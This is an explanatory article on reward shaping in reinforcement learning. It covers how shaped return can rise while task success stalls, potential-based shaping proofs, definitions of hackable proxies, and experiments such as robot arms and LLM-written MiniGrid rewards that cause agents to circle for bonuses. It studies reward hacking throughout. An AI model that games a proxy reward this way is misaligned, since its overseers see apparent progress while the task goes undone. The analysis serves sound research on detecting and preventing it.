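# Reward shaping that raises return but not task performance, and how variance complicates comparing agents

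## Reward, return and the task an agent is meant to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what just happened, and over many attempts changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list Go, poker, data-centre cooling and language-model fine-tuning among the field's successes.

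Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the ones that define the task, to help the program learn. A robot that earns a point for screwing in a light bulb might also earn a fraction of a point for each rung it climbs towards the socket. These extras can help a great deal, but they also count towards the total the program is trained to raise. Sometimes the easiest way to raise that total is to collect the extras and leave the task undone. An engineer who watches only the total then sees what looks like progress. The problem is harder to catch because two training runs of the same program on the same task can, by chance, end with quite different scores.

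### Agents, episodes and returns

An *agent* is the learning program, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, such as its cell in a grid or the position on a chessboard. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until something ends it, such as reaching the goal, crashing or hitting a time limit. After each step, the environment gives the agent a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative.

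The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it in this form:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, which favors finishing sooner. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. When episodes have a known, fixed length, designers can set γ to 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

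Small changes to the reward can change what the return measures. Knox's slides show this with a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal cell. If every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent arrives, the return is minus the number of steps, and the best agent is the fastest one. In a board game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning. Knox recommends designing rewards so that the return has a plain meaning, as it does in both of these examples.

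Designers still need a *task metric*, which measures what they want independently of how they wrote the reward. It might be the share of episodes in which the robot seats the bulb, or the share of software bugs that an agent actually fixes. In the simplest case, the original reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, so the average return equals the success rate. But in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the reward available in practice is often an imperfect proxy for the intended objective. Scoring well on such a proxy while doing poorly on the objective is called reward hacking, and it can happen without any shaping.

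### Why designers add shaping terms

Rewarding only success targets the intended outcome, but an untrained agent may almost never succeed. Murphy calls the reward *sparse* when it is zero for almost all states and actions. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, also notes that a success signal shows whether a robot completed the task but gives little information about its execution along the way.

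*SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, includes an example in which failed attempts provide no learning signal. Its learning algorithm compares the returns from several attempts at the same task and pushes the policy towards the attempts that did better than the others. When four attempts all fail, each has a return of 0, so the algorithm learns nothing from them and the computing time is wasted. The remedy is to add 0.1 to the return for every successful call to a software tool and subtract 0.1 for every failed call. Four failed attempts might then have returns of 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, which lets the algorithm favour some over others.

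When failed attempts earn points for successful tool calls, the attempt with more of them gets the higher return. Whether it also came closer to doing the task depends on how well the designers guessed which actions help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a guess that failed. The designers gave a model meant to repair software bugs points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a list of changes. The points broke the ties between failed attempts and kept the training going, but the model learned to make more edits and run more tests without solving anything.

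### Two parts of one total

A *shaping term* F is a reward that designers add to the original reward r at a given step. Bahrpeyma states the arrangement compactly: the agent trains on the sum of the two, while researchers judge it on the original reward alone. Adding up over an episode gives

Σγᵗ(rₜ + Fₜ) = Σγᵗrₜ + ΣγᵗFₜ

or, in words, *shaped return* = *task return* + the sum of the shaping terms. The identity is trivial, and most of the difficulty in reading shaped learning curves comes from it. Suppose the shaped return rises by 3. The task return may have risen by 3 while the shaping terms stayed put. It may equally have fallen by 1 while the shaping terms brought in 4 more. Nobody can tell these apart from the total.

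The shaping terms usually outweigh the original reward because they arrive much more often. *LaGEA* (2025), a method for training robot arms, adds a weighted signal from a vision-language model to a sparse task reward. According to its description, this dense signal can overpower the sparse one "if used naively".

Logging reward terms separately solves the narrow problem of telling them apart. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, does this for every term, so anyone can break a score down into its sources. Knox advises designers to write the reward without shaping first, add any shaping as a separate function, and plot both returns over training. He also observes that in practice most reinforcement learning problems have only one reward function, the shaped one. In that case there is no record of which parts of the reward were shaping.

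### A corridor with a goal ten steps away

An agent starts in a corridor, with a goal 10 steps ahead and open space behind. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. To help the agent, its designers add a reward of 0.1 for every step that brings it closer to the goal. There is no penalty for stepping back. The episode ends after 100 steps if the agent has not reached the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

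An agent that walks straight to the goal gets 0.1 for each of its 10 steps and 1 for arriving, so its shaped return is 2. An agent that alternates between stepping forward and back until time runs out takes 50 forward steps and gets a return of 5, but never reaches the goal. The table adds three other behaviors.

| Behaviour | Task return | Sum of shaping terms | Shaped return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
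| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Walks straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin at every step (average) | 0.32 | 4.25 | 4.57 | 32% |
| Steps back and forth | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Steps back and forth, then arrives on step 100 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 100% |

The coin-tosser has learned nothing and reaches the goal by accident in about a third of its episodes, yet its shaped return is more than twice that of the straight walker, which does the task perfectly. If training turned the coin-tosser into the straight walker, the learning curve would show shaped return falling while task performance improved.

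The fault lies in how the bonus adds up, not in the learning algorithm. Pacing earns a shaped return of 5 and walking earns 2, so an algorithm that maximises shaped return ought to prefer pacing, and a stronger algorithm would be more likely to find it. Pacing earns half the step limit times the bonus, while walking earns 1 plus ten times the bonus. With a limit of 100 steps, pacing earns more once the bonus exceeds 0.025. With a bonus of 0.1, pacing earns more once the limit exceeds 40 steps, so a designer who tested the reward on short episodes and then lengthened them could make pacing earn more than walking without changing the reward.

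Knox has nearly the same example, a grid that gives a reward of 1 for each action towards the goal, and he leaves his audience with the question of whether an agent that maximises its return there will ever finish. In Murphy's version, a soccer player earns a reward for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which bonuses that an agent can collect at every step may favour longer episodes and a delayed finish. *Fiatlux* avoids a similar problem. A bulb that sits in its socket stays there, so a reward at every step for a seated bulb would have rewarded the robot for waiting until the episode ended. *Fiatlux* gives a completion bonus only once, and most of its progress rewards equal the change in a progress score, so a step back loses what the step forward earned. Rewarding the change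 in a score is a case of potential-based shaping, in which the reward is the discounted change in a fixed score assigned to each state.

The last row of the table shows that the task metric also needs careful choice. An agent that can count its steps does best by pacing for 90 steps and then walking to the goal just in time, and its success rate is perfect. If the designers wanted the agent to reach the goal quickly, they should have measured time to arrival instead of success rate. The undiscounted task return has the same problem as success rate, since it is 1 whether the agent arrives on step 10 or step 100. Murphy illustrates this with a small corridor in which, without discounting, stepping away from the goal looks as good as stepping towards it, because the agent can still get there later. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the short route better.

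### Three outcomes and two comparisons

When shaped return rises, the task metric can improve, stay flat or fall. All three can happen in the corridor. An agent that starts out standing still improves on both measures if it learns to walk to the goal. If it learns to pace instead, its shaped return rises from 0 to 5 while its success rate stays at zero. If the coin-tosser learns to pace, its shaped return rises from 4.57 to 5 while its success rate falls from 32% to zero. *Misleading shaping* covers the last two cases, in which shaped return rises but the task metric does not.

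Reward shaping has improved task performance in some real projects but not in others. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined a bonus for success with a shaping term built from a progress score, and plotted success rate instead of return. On two hard robot-arm tasks, their agents succeeded nearly every time, while the rival methods stayed below 15%. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports no such gain from shaping when training a model to write code. Partial credit for passing some of the tests made the reward signal smoother but did not change the final solve rate, so a team that watched only the reward curve would have recorded a success.

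Whether task performance has improved or fallen depends on what it is compared with. A shaped agent can be compared with itself earlier in training, or with an agent that had the same training without the shaping terms. The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose a shaped agent's success rate climbs from 10% to 40%, while an unshaped agent on the same budget reaches 70%. The shaped agent improved during training, but its designers would have done better to leave the shaping out. Or suppose the shaped agent peaks at 60% and falls back to 40% as its shaped return keeps rising, while the unshaped agent stays at zero. The shaping has begun to mislead the agent late in training, but the agent still does better than it would without shaping, so the sensible choice is to keep the policy from the peak.

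Bahrpeyma proposes reporting both an unshaped baseline and the task criterion measured throughout training. Without the baseline, a gain might come from another difference in the training set-up. Readers also need the task measurements, because they can't otherwise infer that an improvement in the shaped signal means better performance.

Shaped return is unsuitable for the second comparison because the two agents' returns are on different scales. In the corridor, an unshaped agent can get a return of at most 1, while the shaped agent can get up to 6.5. Even the same straight walk gets 2 with the bonus and 1 without it, and it would get 3 if the bonus were doubled. Researchers therefore have to score both agents by the original reward or by the task metric, whatever reward each agent trained on. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example,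 plots every learning curve in the environment's original reward.

The scale of the shaped return can also change within a single training run. *LaGEA* reduces the weight on its shaping signal as the agent grows more competent, so the same behaviour earns a different shaped return early in training than it does later. With such methods, even comparing an agent with earlier versions of itself requires the task return or the task metric.

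### An average return is an estimate

A *training run* is one complete training of an agent from one *random seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. The same method produces a different agent when the seed changes. To measure a trained agent, researchers average its results over *evaluation episodes*, in which it acts but does not learn. Chance affects both training and evaluation. An agent whose true success rate is 50% will score 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, in about one of every three evaluations of ten episodes. Murphy warns that experiments in this field can have very high variance, which makes it hard to draw valid conclusions. The learning curves in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* use 10 evaluation episodes and 5 seeds. If each of the five agents plays ten episodes, every point on the curve reflects fifty episodes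 but only five independent training runs.

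## What proofs say about added reward terms

The agent in the corridor could raise its return by pacing back and forth because it received no penalty for stepping back. Ng, Harada and Russell published a general remedy in 1999, in response to an agent with the same fault. As Bahrpeyma recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the cyclist learned to collect that reward by riding in circles instead of reaching the goal. The remedy is to take back the reward for progress when the agent loses that progress.

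### The theorem and its proof

The designer first assigns every state s a fixed number Φ(s), its *potential*, which usually expresses how promising the state looks. A move from state s to state s′ then adds this shaping term to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) restates Ng, Harada and Russell's result that adding a potential-based term F to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the probabilities of moving between states. This property is called policy invariance. The designer does not need to know how the environment works, and even a badly guessed potential preserves the optimal policies.

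The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives there and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. The two cancel, and so do the pairs for every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If G is the task return and G′ the shaped return, what remains is

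G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no shaping term other than a difference of potentials is safe for *all* environments. Bahrpeyma points out that this is weaker than the claim people often take it to be, that every other shaping term is harmful. For example, suppose the designer adds a second copy of the task's own reward. Every return doubles and the ranking of policies stays the same, yet the added term is not, in general, a difference of potentials. It is safe only because it matches this task. In a task with a different goal, the same bonus could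 draw the agent to the wrong place.

Jenner and colleagues considered a designer who knows something about the environment, such as that an agent in a grid cannot move diagonally or jump across the board. They proved that the potential form is still the only one that is safe for every task reward and every environment consistent with that knowledge, as long as different actions could lead to different next states. An endless, discounted version of the corridor meets this condition, so knowing that the agent moves one cell at a time does not give the designer any other form with the same guarantee.

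Knowing the task reward helps in finding harmless shaping terms. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment has harmless shaping terms that are not potential-based. The paper's method compares the value of each action with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. This requires the true value of each action, but an agent in training has only estimates.

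### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor, a natural potential is −0.1 times the distance to the goal. It is −1 at the start, −0.1 one step before the goal and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, a step forward adds 0.1 to the reward and a step back subtracts 0.1.

| Behaviour | Task return | Sum of shaping terms | Shaped return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
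| Steps back and forth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin at every step (average) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 32% |
| Stops one step short of the goal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Walks straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Pacing has dropped from 5 to 0, and the straight walker now has the highest shaped return in the table. The coin-tosser's shaping reward averages zero because its forward and backward steps cancel out.

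If an agent that stood still learns to walk nine steps and wait there, one step short of the goal, until time runs out, its shaped return rises from 0 to 0.9 while its success rate stays at zero. If the coin-tosser learns the same behavior, its shaped return nearly triples while its success rate falls from 32% to zero. The shaping is misleading in both cases, even though the shaping term has the form the proofs require.

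This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the best policy, which still reaches the goal. But the proof also requires the term γᵀΦ(s_T) to vanish. It does not vanish in an episode that stops after 100 steps, so the agent's return includes the discounted potential of its final state.

Discounting can also make a learning curve misleading. With γ at 0.99, an agent that stands still at the start earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) − (−1), or 0.01, on every step. Bahrpeyma notes that single moves around a loop can also earn a positive reward under potential-based shaping. The theorem guarantees only that the *discounted* shaping total is the same for every policy. Standing still forever has a discounted shaping total of 1, the same as the straight walker's. But if the designers plot the undiscounted sum of rewards, a thousand steps of standing still add 10.

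### Where an episode stops

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that nonzero potential at a final state can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent starts from a state with potential 0 and chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first choice returns 100 + 10γ and the second returns 1,000γ. The second return is higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the returns are about 110 for the first choice and 990 for the second.

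Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. He now explains that this fails because the designer can recreate the same imbalance one step earlier, in the states from which the agent enters the final ones. The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, and to compute the last shaping term with that zero. This applies to time limits as well as to goals. A cell in the middle of the corridor has zero potential if an episode reaches its time limit there, but keeps its usual potential in every episode that passes through it.

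With this correction, every corridor agent's shaped return is exactly 1 higher than its task return, so shaped return can no longer rise unless task return does. The agents that stand still, pace or stop one step short all get a shaped return of 1, the coin-tosser averages 1.32 and the straight walker gets 2.

The same care is necessary with several agents. Grześ describes a two-player game in which the players' joint moves lead to payoffs of +10, −10 or +9. No sensible pair of strategies ends at −10, because the first player can do better by changing its opening move. But a large enough potential on the final state with the −10 payoff makes it a stable outcome.

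The correction has a drawback in tasks that reward only reaching the goal, which Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. Once the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. In the corridor, the agent that waited beside the goal and the one that never moved both get a return of 1. The shaping rewards still differ along the way and may guide the agent early on, but its returns give it no lasting reason to explore near the goal.

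Grześ found an extreme case in R-max, an algorithm that explores by assuming that any state it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible return. When R-max plans, its calculation stops at these unknown states, so they count as final. If they all have zero potential, the algorithm explores exactly as it would without shaping, even when the potential function is very informative. The designer can change its exploration only by giving unknown states different potentials. Grześ proves that any potentials of zero or above preserve the algorithm's optimism, a looser condition than in earlier work.

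Cipollone and colleagues deliberately give up invariance by leaving the final potentials in place, and they recover the right policy by training two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the original reward and supplies the final policy. If the learning algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose, the second learner converges on the optimal policy as experience accumulates. The shaping then affects only which experience the learners train on.

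### Advice that turned out not to be safe

A potential assigns scores to states, but people more often give advice about actions, such as "move right or down". In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, a method for turning any such advice into a potential. The agent learns the potential during training, and the update rule pushes the shaping term towards the advice reward until the two are equal when the potential converges. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method preserves the optimal policy as long as the potential starts at zero everywhere.

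Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof. An agent of this kind estimates the *value* of each action, meaning the return it can expect after taking that action in its current state, and picks the action with the highest value. Shaping lowers each value by a potential. When the potential depends only on the state, every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Here the potential also depends on the action, so the agent has to add the lost amount back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues took that amount to be the potential at the start of training, which was zero, so they added nothing back. Behboudian and colleagues showed that it is the current potential, which is no longer zero.

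They confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that rewarded moves away from it. In results averaged over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge on the best route, even with more exploration. Agents that added back the current potential did find it. The original experiments, on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, could not have exposed the flaw because they used only helpful advice, which pushes an agent towards the policy it should learn anyway.

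The corrected method has a different defect. When Behboudian and colleagues gave it good advice on the small grid, the agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to steady positive advice driving the potential further below zero over time. The agent then adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

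Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It adds a preference for the advised actions to the agent's choice of action, and fades that preference to zero during training. It sped up learning with good advice and still found the best route with bad advice. However, they chose how fast the preference faded based on the quality of the advice, which a designer may not know. They used the fastest setting for the bad adviser and the slowest for the good one on the small grid.

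The theorem still holds if potentials change during training, provided they depend only on states. Each shaping term must use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma sets out this condition, which goes back to Devlin and Kudenko in 2012. Many agents store experience and learn from it repeatedly, and if the software updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel.

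### What a finite training run learns

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but training may stop long before the agent finds one of them. Wiewiora showed in 2003 how potentials affect a simple learner that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. As Bahrpeyma explains the result, training this learner with potential-based shaping is equivalent to training it without shaping after adding each state's potential to the initial estimates for its actions. Training is faster if these initial estimates are good, but the learner has to correct them through experience if they are bad. The equivalence holds for the usual ways of choosing actions, though not for neural networks in general.

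Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much learning depends on the agent's initial value estimates. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells, they used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which is the best possible choice. With this potential, every optimal action has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action has a negative one. Yet agents whose estimates all started at 1, or all at −1, failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at 0 converged quickly but then went through a long unstable period, and starting at 0.01 removed the instability.

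The initial value estimates affect which actions the agent tries during the first few updates. If every estimate starts well above zero, each action turns out worse than expected, so the agent tries them all, perhaps several times. When the estimates start well below zero, the first mediocre action looks better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it. Müller and Kudenko derive the threshold between these cases. After the first visit, an action's estimate rises only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial estimate.

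A potential can also penalize a real improvement. With γ at 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 10 to 10.1 earns 0.99 × 10.1 − 10, which is −0.001. The theorem still holds over an endless episode, because the discounted shaping rewards sum to an amount that depends only on the starting state, but an agent early in training acts on the immediate penalty.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the reward by b on every step that doesn't end the episode, without changing the designer's ranking of the states. They tested several shifts on a grid with γ = 0.95, running each setting five times. When only the goal carried a reward, the agents converged within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched their initial estimates. All these agents had the same optimal policy because their shaping was potential-based.

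In a version of the task with a reward of −1 per step, even the right shift was unreliable. For initial estimates of zero, the formula lowers every potential by 20. But Grześ requires a state where an episode stops to keep a potential of zero, to protect the optimal policy. The agent therefore gets a large bonus wherever it is when an episode stops, including at the time limit of 250 steps. Some runs converged very quickly, while others got stuck moving in and out of a cell where the agent had once reached the time limit. Müller and Kudenko expect random exploration to free these runs, but only with much longer training.

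The guarantee does not ensure better performance on harder tasks either. Forbes and colleagues report that on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, earlier methods that preserve the optimal policies could not beat an agent trained with the raw exploration bonus.

### When a proxy can be hacked

A shaped reward is one example of a proxy reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when optimising a proxy is safe. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. Otherwise the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

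Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would like better, so this proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward, so it is unhackable.

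That conclusion depends on the robot following a fixed plan. Suppose it may also act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Cleaning the attic one day in ten and otherwise doing nothing earns 0.1 under both, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

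The proof uses a policy's *visit counts*, which are how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count. Return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts, like height on a flat, tilted board, and the reward function sets the direction of the tilt. If the true reward and a proxy set different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A policy whose action probabilities can be adjusted freely can make such a change.

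Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered, because both groups contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the group.

Potential-based shaping passes this severe test because, in the infinite-horizon, discounted setting, it does not change how policies rank. Grześ gives a second proof of this invariance in terms of visit counts. Every arrival in a state must match a departure from it, apart from the start of the episode, so the potentials cancel and the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return. Combined with the result of Skalse and colleagues, this means that any shaping term that reorders even two policies either makes the shaped reward hackable or gives all policies the same return.

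For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither flat nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts. They gradually change the true reward towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, and stop when a pair is tied, because a tie does not count as a reversal. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the policies that never act at random form a finite list, which is why the cleaning robot could have a safe proxy. The saved versions of an agent from one training run are also a finite list. Designers can directly compare how the true reward and the proxy rank them, but finding no reversals there does not rule out reversals among the policies that further training would produce.

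Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if it is hackable only because of a policy that training would never find. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes but could, in principle, have solved climate change instead. Hackability means that optimising the proxy *could* do damage, and experiments are needed to show how often it does.

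### Two definitions and a flat task metric

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as one trained to imitate people. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, which is why the proxy looked like a reasonable choice. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy had.

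The original corridor, with its unrefunded bonus of 0.1, fits this description. If the coin-tosser is the base policy, the shaped reward and the task reward have a correlation of about 0.8 over the steps it takes, because the reward of 1 for arriving is much larger than the bonuses. An agent that then learns to pace raises its shaped return but no longer arrives. The strong correlation does not prevent this because it was measured on the base policy's steps, and pacing produces a different mix of steps.

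The two definitions classify smaller losses differently. The table shows four cases in which shaped return rises, assuming that the success rate is the true return and that the proxy correlates with it under the base policy.

| Change in success rate | Success rate of the base policy | Misleading shaping | Opposite rankings (Skalse and colleagues) | Below the base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
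|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0% to 100% | 0% | No | No | No |
| Stays at 0% | 0% | Yes | No | No |
| Falls from 60% to 40% | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falls from 60% to 40% | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the agent has lost a third of its successes since its peak. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers the reversal between its peak and final versions, but Laidlaw and colleagues' does not, because the final version is still better than the policy the agent started from.

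Neither definition covers the flat case in the second row. Skalse and colleagues require a strict fall in true return, and they note that even an unhackable proxy can improve while the true return stays equal. If the cleaning robot switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic, the proxy that ignores the kitchen rises from 0 to 1, but the owner still has one clean room. In the corridor, an agent that learns to wait one step short of the goal raises its shaped return from 0 to 0.9, but its task return doesn't fall because it had never reached the goal. Proving that a shaped reward is unhackable therefore rules out a fall in task return while shaped return rises, but designers still have to measure task performance to find out whether a rising curve means any progress.

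## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Proofs show which shaping terms could mislead an agent, but an agent in training may never find the behaviour that a faulty reward favours. Researchers can check whether it does by using simulated control tasks, such as steering a robot arm or moving through a grid. The software can record both the reward earned in each episode and whether the agent succeeded.

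### Progress paid at every step

In a recent example, Zhang and colleagues trained robot-arm agents on a success bonus and a potential built from a progress score. A language model writes the code for the score, which is the number of finished subtasks, such as moving to an object or grasping it, plus the progress on the current one. To test whether the potential-based form mattered, they trained other agents with the progress score itself as the reward at every step. They ran each version with five random seeds on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks.

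When the score itself was the reward, the reward per episode rose during training, while the success rate rose at first and then fell. The potential-based agents converged stably. Zhang and colleagues show both measures as curves and give no final scores in the text. The success curve shows that the agents rewarded with the score had begun to learn the task before further training on this progress reward made them worse, whereas agents that never succeed may find the task too hard.

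Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to episodes in which the agent fails but still earns a high reward. One of the generated progress functions in the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. In a pick-and-place task, the score climbs towards 3 as the arm carries the object to its goal, but the code sets it to 1 when the object arrives.

Suppose the arm has the object close to the goal by step 100 of a 500-step episode, where it scores 2.8 per step, and γ is 0.99. Holding the object there until the end adds about 100 to the discounted return. Delivering it and then scoring 1 at every remaining step adds about 36. Correcting the final score would remove this fault unless success ended the episode, in which case an agent that delivered the object at step 100 would give up 400 steps of reward.

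The potential-based form makes even this faulty score fairly harmless. The shaping terms cancel except for the scores at the start and end of the episode, and by step 500 discounting has shrunk a final score of 2.8 to about 0.02. Waiting beside the goal therefore earns almost nothing, and the agent misses the success bonus.

The comparison may overstate how much the potential-based form helped. Zhang and colleagues describe the other agents' reward as the progress score alone, apparently without the success bonus, so the agents may have differed in both the form of the shaping and the presence of the bonus. They also do not name the task behind the two curves, so readers cannot tell whether a fault like the one in the appendix caused the decline.

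### A missing discount factor

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewarding the *change* in progress can still discourage an agent from finishing if the designer leaves out the discount factor, even though this reward looks safer because an agent that moves back loses what it gained. The experiment used physical robot arms instead of a simulator. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, estimated progress from camera images on a scale from 0 to 1.

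The full method gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and adds the potential-based term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is estimated progress. Its success rate averaged 85.0% across three tasks, compared with 41.3% without the policy-invariant shaping. Tan and colleagues report that the arms learned to reach "good-enough" states and then stopped improving. Their table lists success rates but not returns or the number of training runs, so it shows a large loss in task performance but not whether shaped return rose at the same time.

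The unsafe reward they analyse is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which differs from the potential-based term only by the missing γ. Over an endless episode, its discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

Only −Φ(s₀) would remain if the γ were included. Without it, the return also depends on the agent's progress at every later step, so a temporary setback lowers the return even if the agent fully recovers.

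Suppose an arm has reached a progress score of 0.9 on a task where it must insert a part. An attempt works half the time and raises the score to 1. If it fails, the part slips, the score drops to 0.3, and the arm needs 20 steps to get back to 0.9. With γ at 0.98, the value in the real-robot experiments, a failure reduces the return by 0.6 immediately, and the recovery adds back only 0.4 after discounting. An attempt therefore changes the return by 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or −0.05, on average. Holding still changes it by 0, so the arm gets a higher expected return if it never tries to insert the part.

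A reward of 1 for completion would raise the value of the same attempt to 0.45 and make it worthwhile. The missing discount factor therefore does the most harm when progress is the only reward, as in the version Tan and colleagues analyse. If their ablation also left out the completion reward, that omission accounts for some of the 43.7 points.

Even the full method preserves only the goal that its designers encoded. On the real robots, the software counts a task as complete when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95. An arm that reached a pose where the model overestimated progress could receive the completion reward without doing the task, and policy invariance would preserve that mistake. Tan and colleagues recognise that the model may give falsely high scores in unfamiliar states. They propose an optional check that gives its estimates less weight when predictions anchored to the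 start disagree with those anchored to the goal.

### Rewards written by language models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports examples of both harmful and helpful shaping. Its main experiments use nine tasks from MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, a description of each task and asked it to write a shaped reward function. They then trained agents for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, using ten random seeds for each task and type of reward.

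One of the functions for DoorKey-8×8 added 0.02 to the reward for every step forward, so fifty steps forward earned as much as a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles. It accumulated a high reward that had almost nothing to do with opening the door, and it succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. The researchers call this failure *reward flooding*. Agents without any shaping averaged 2.3%, so the flooded agent was no worse at the task than they were.

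The table gives average success rates over the last 100 training episodes. For the third column, the language model revised its function up to three times after short test runs.

| Task | No shaping | Language model, first attempt | Language model, after revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
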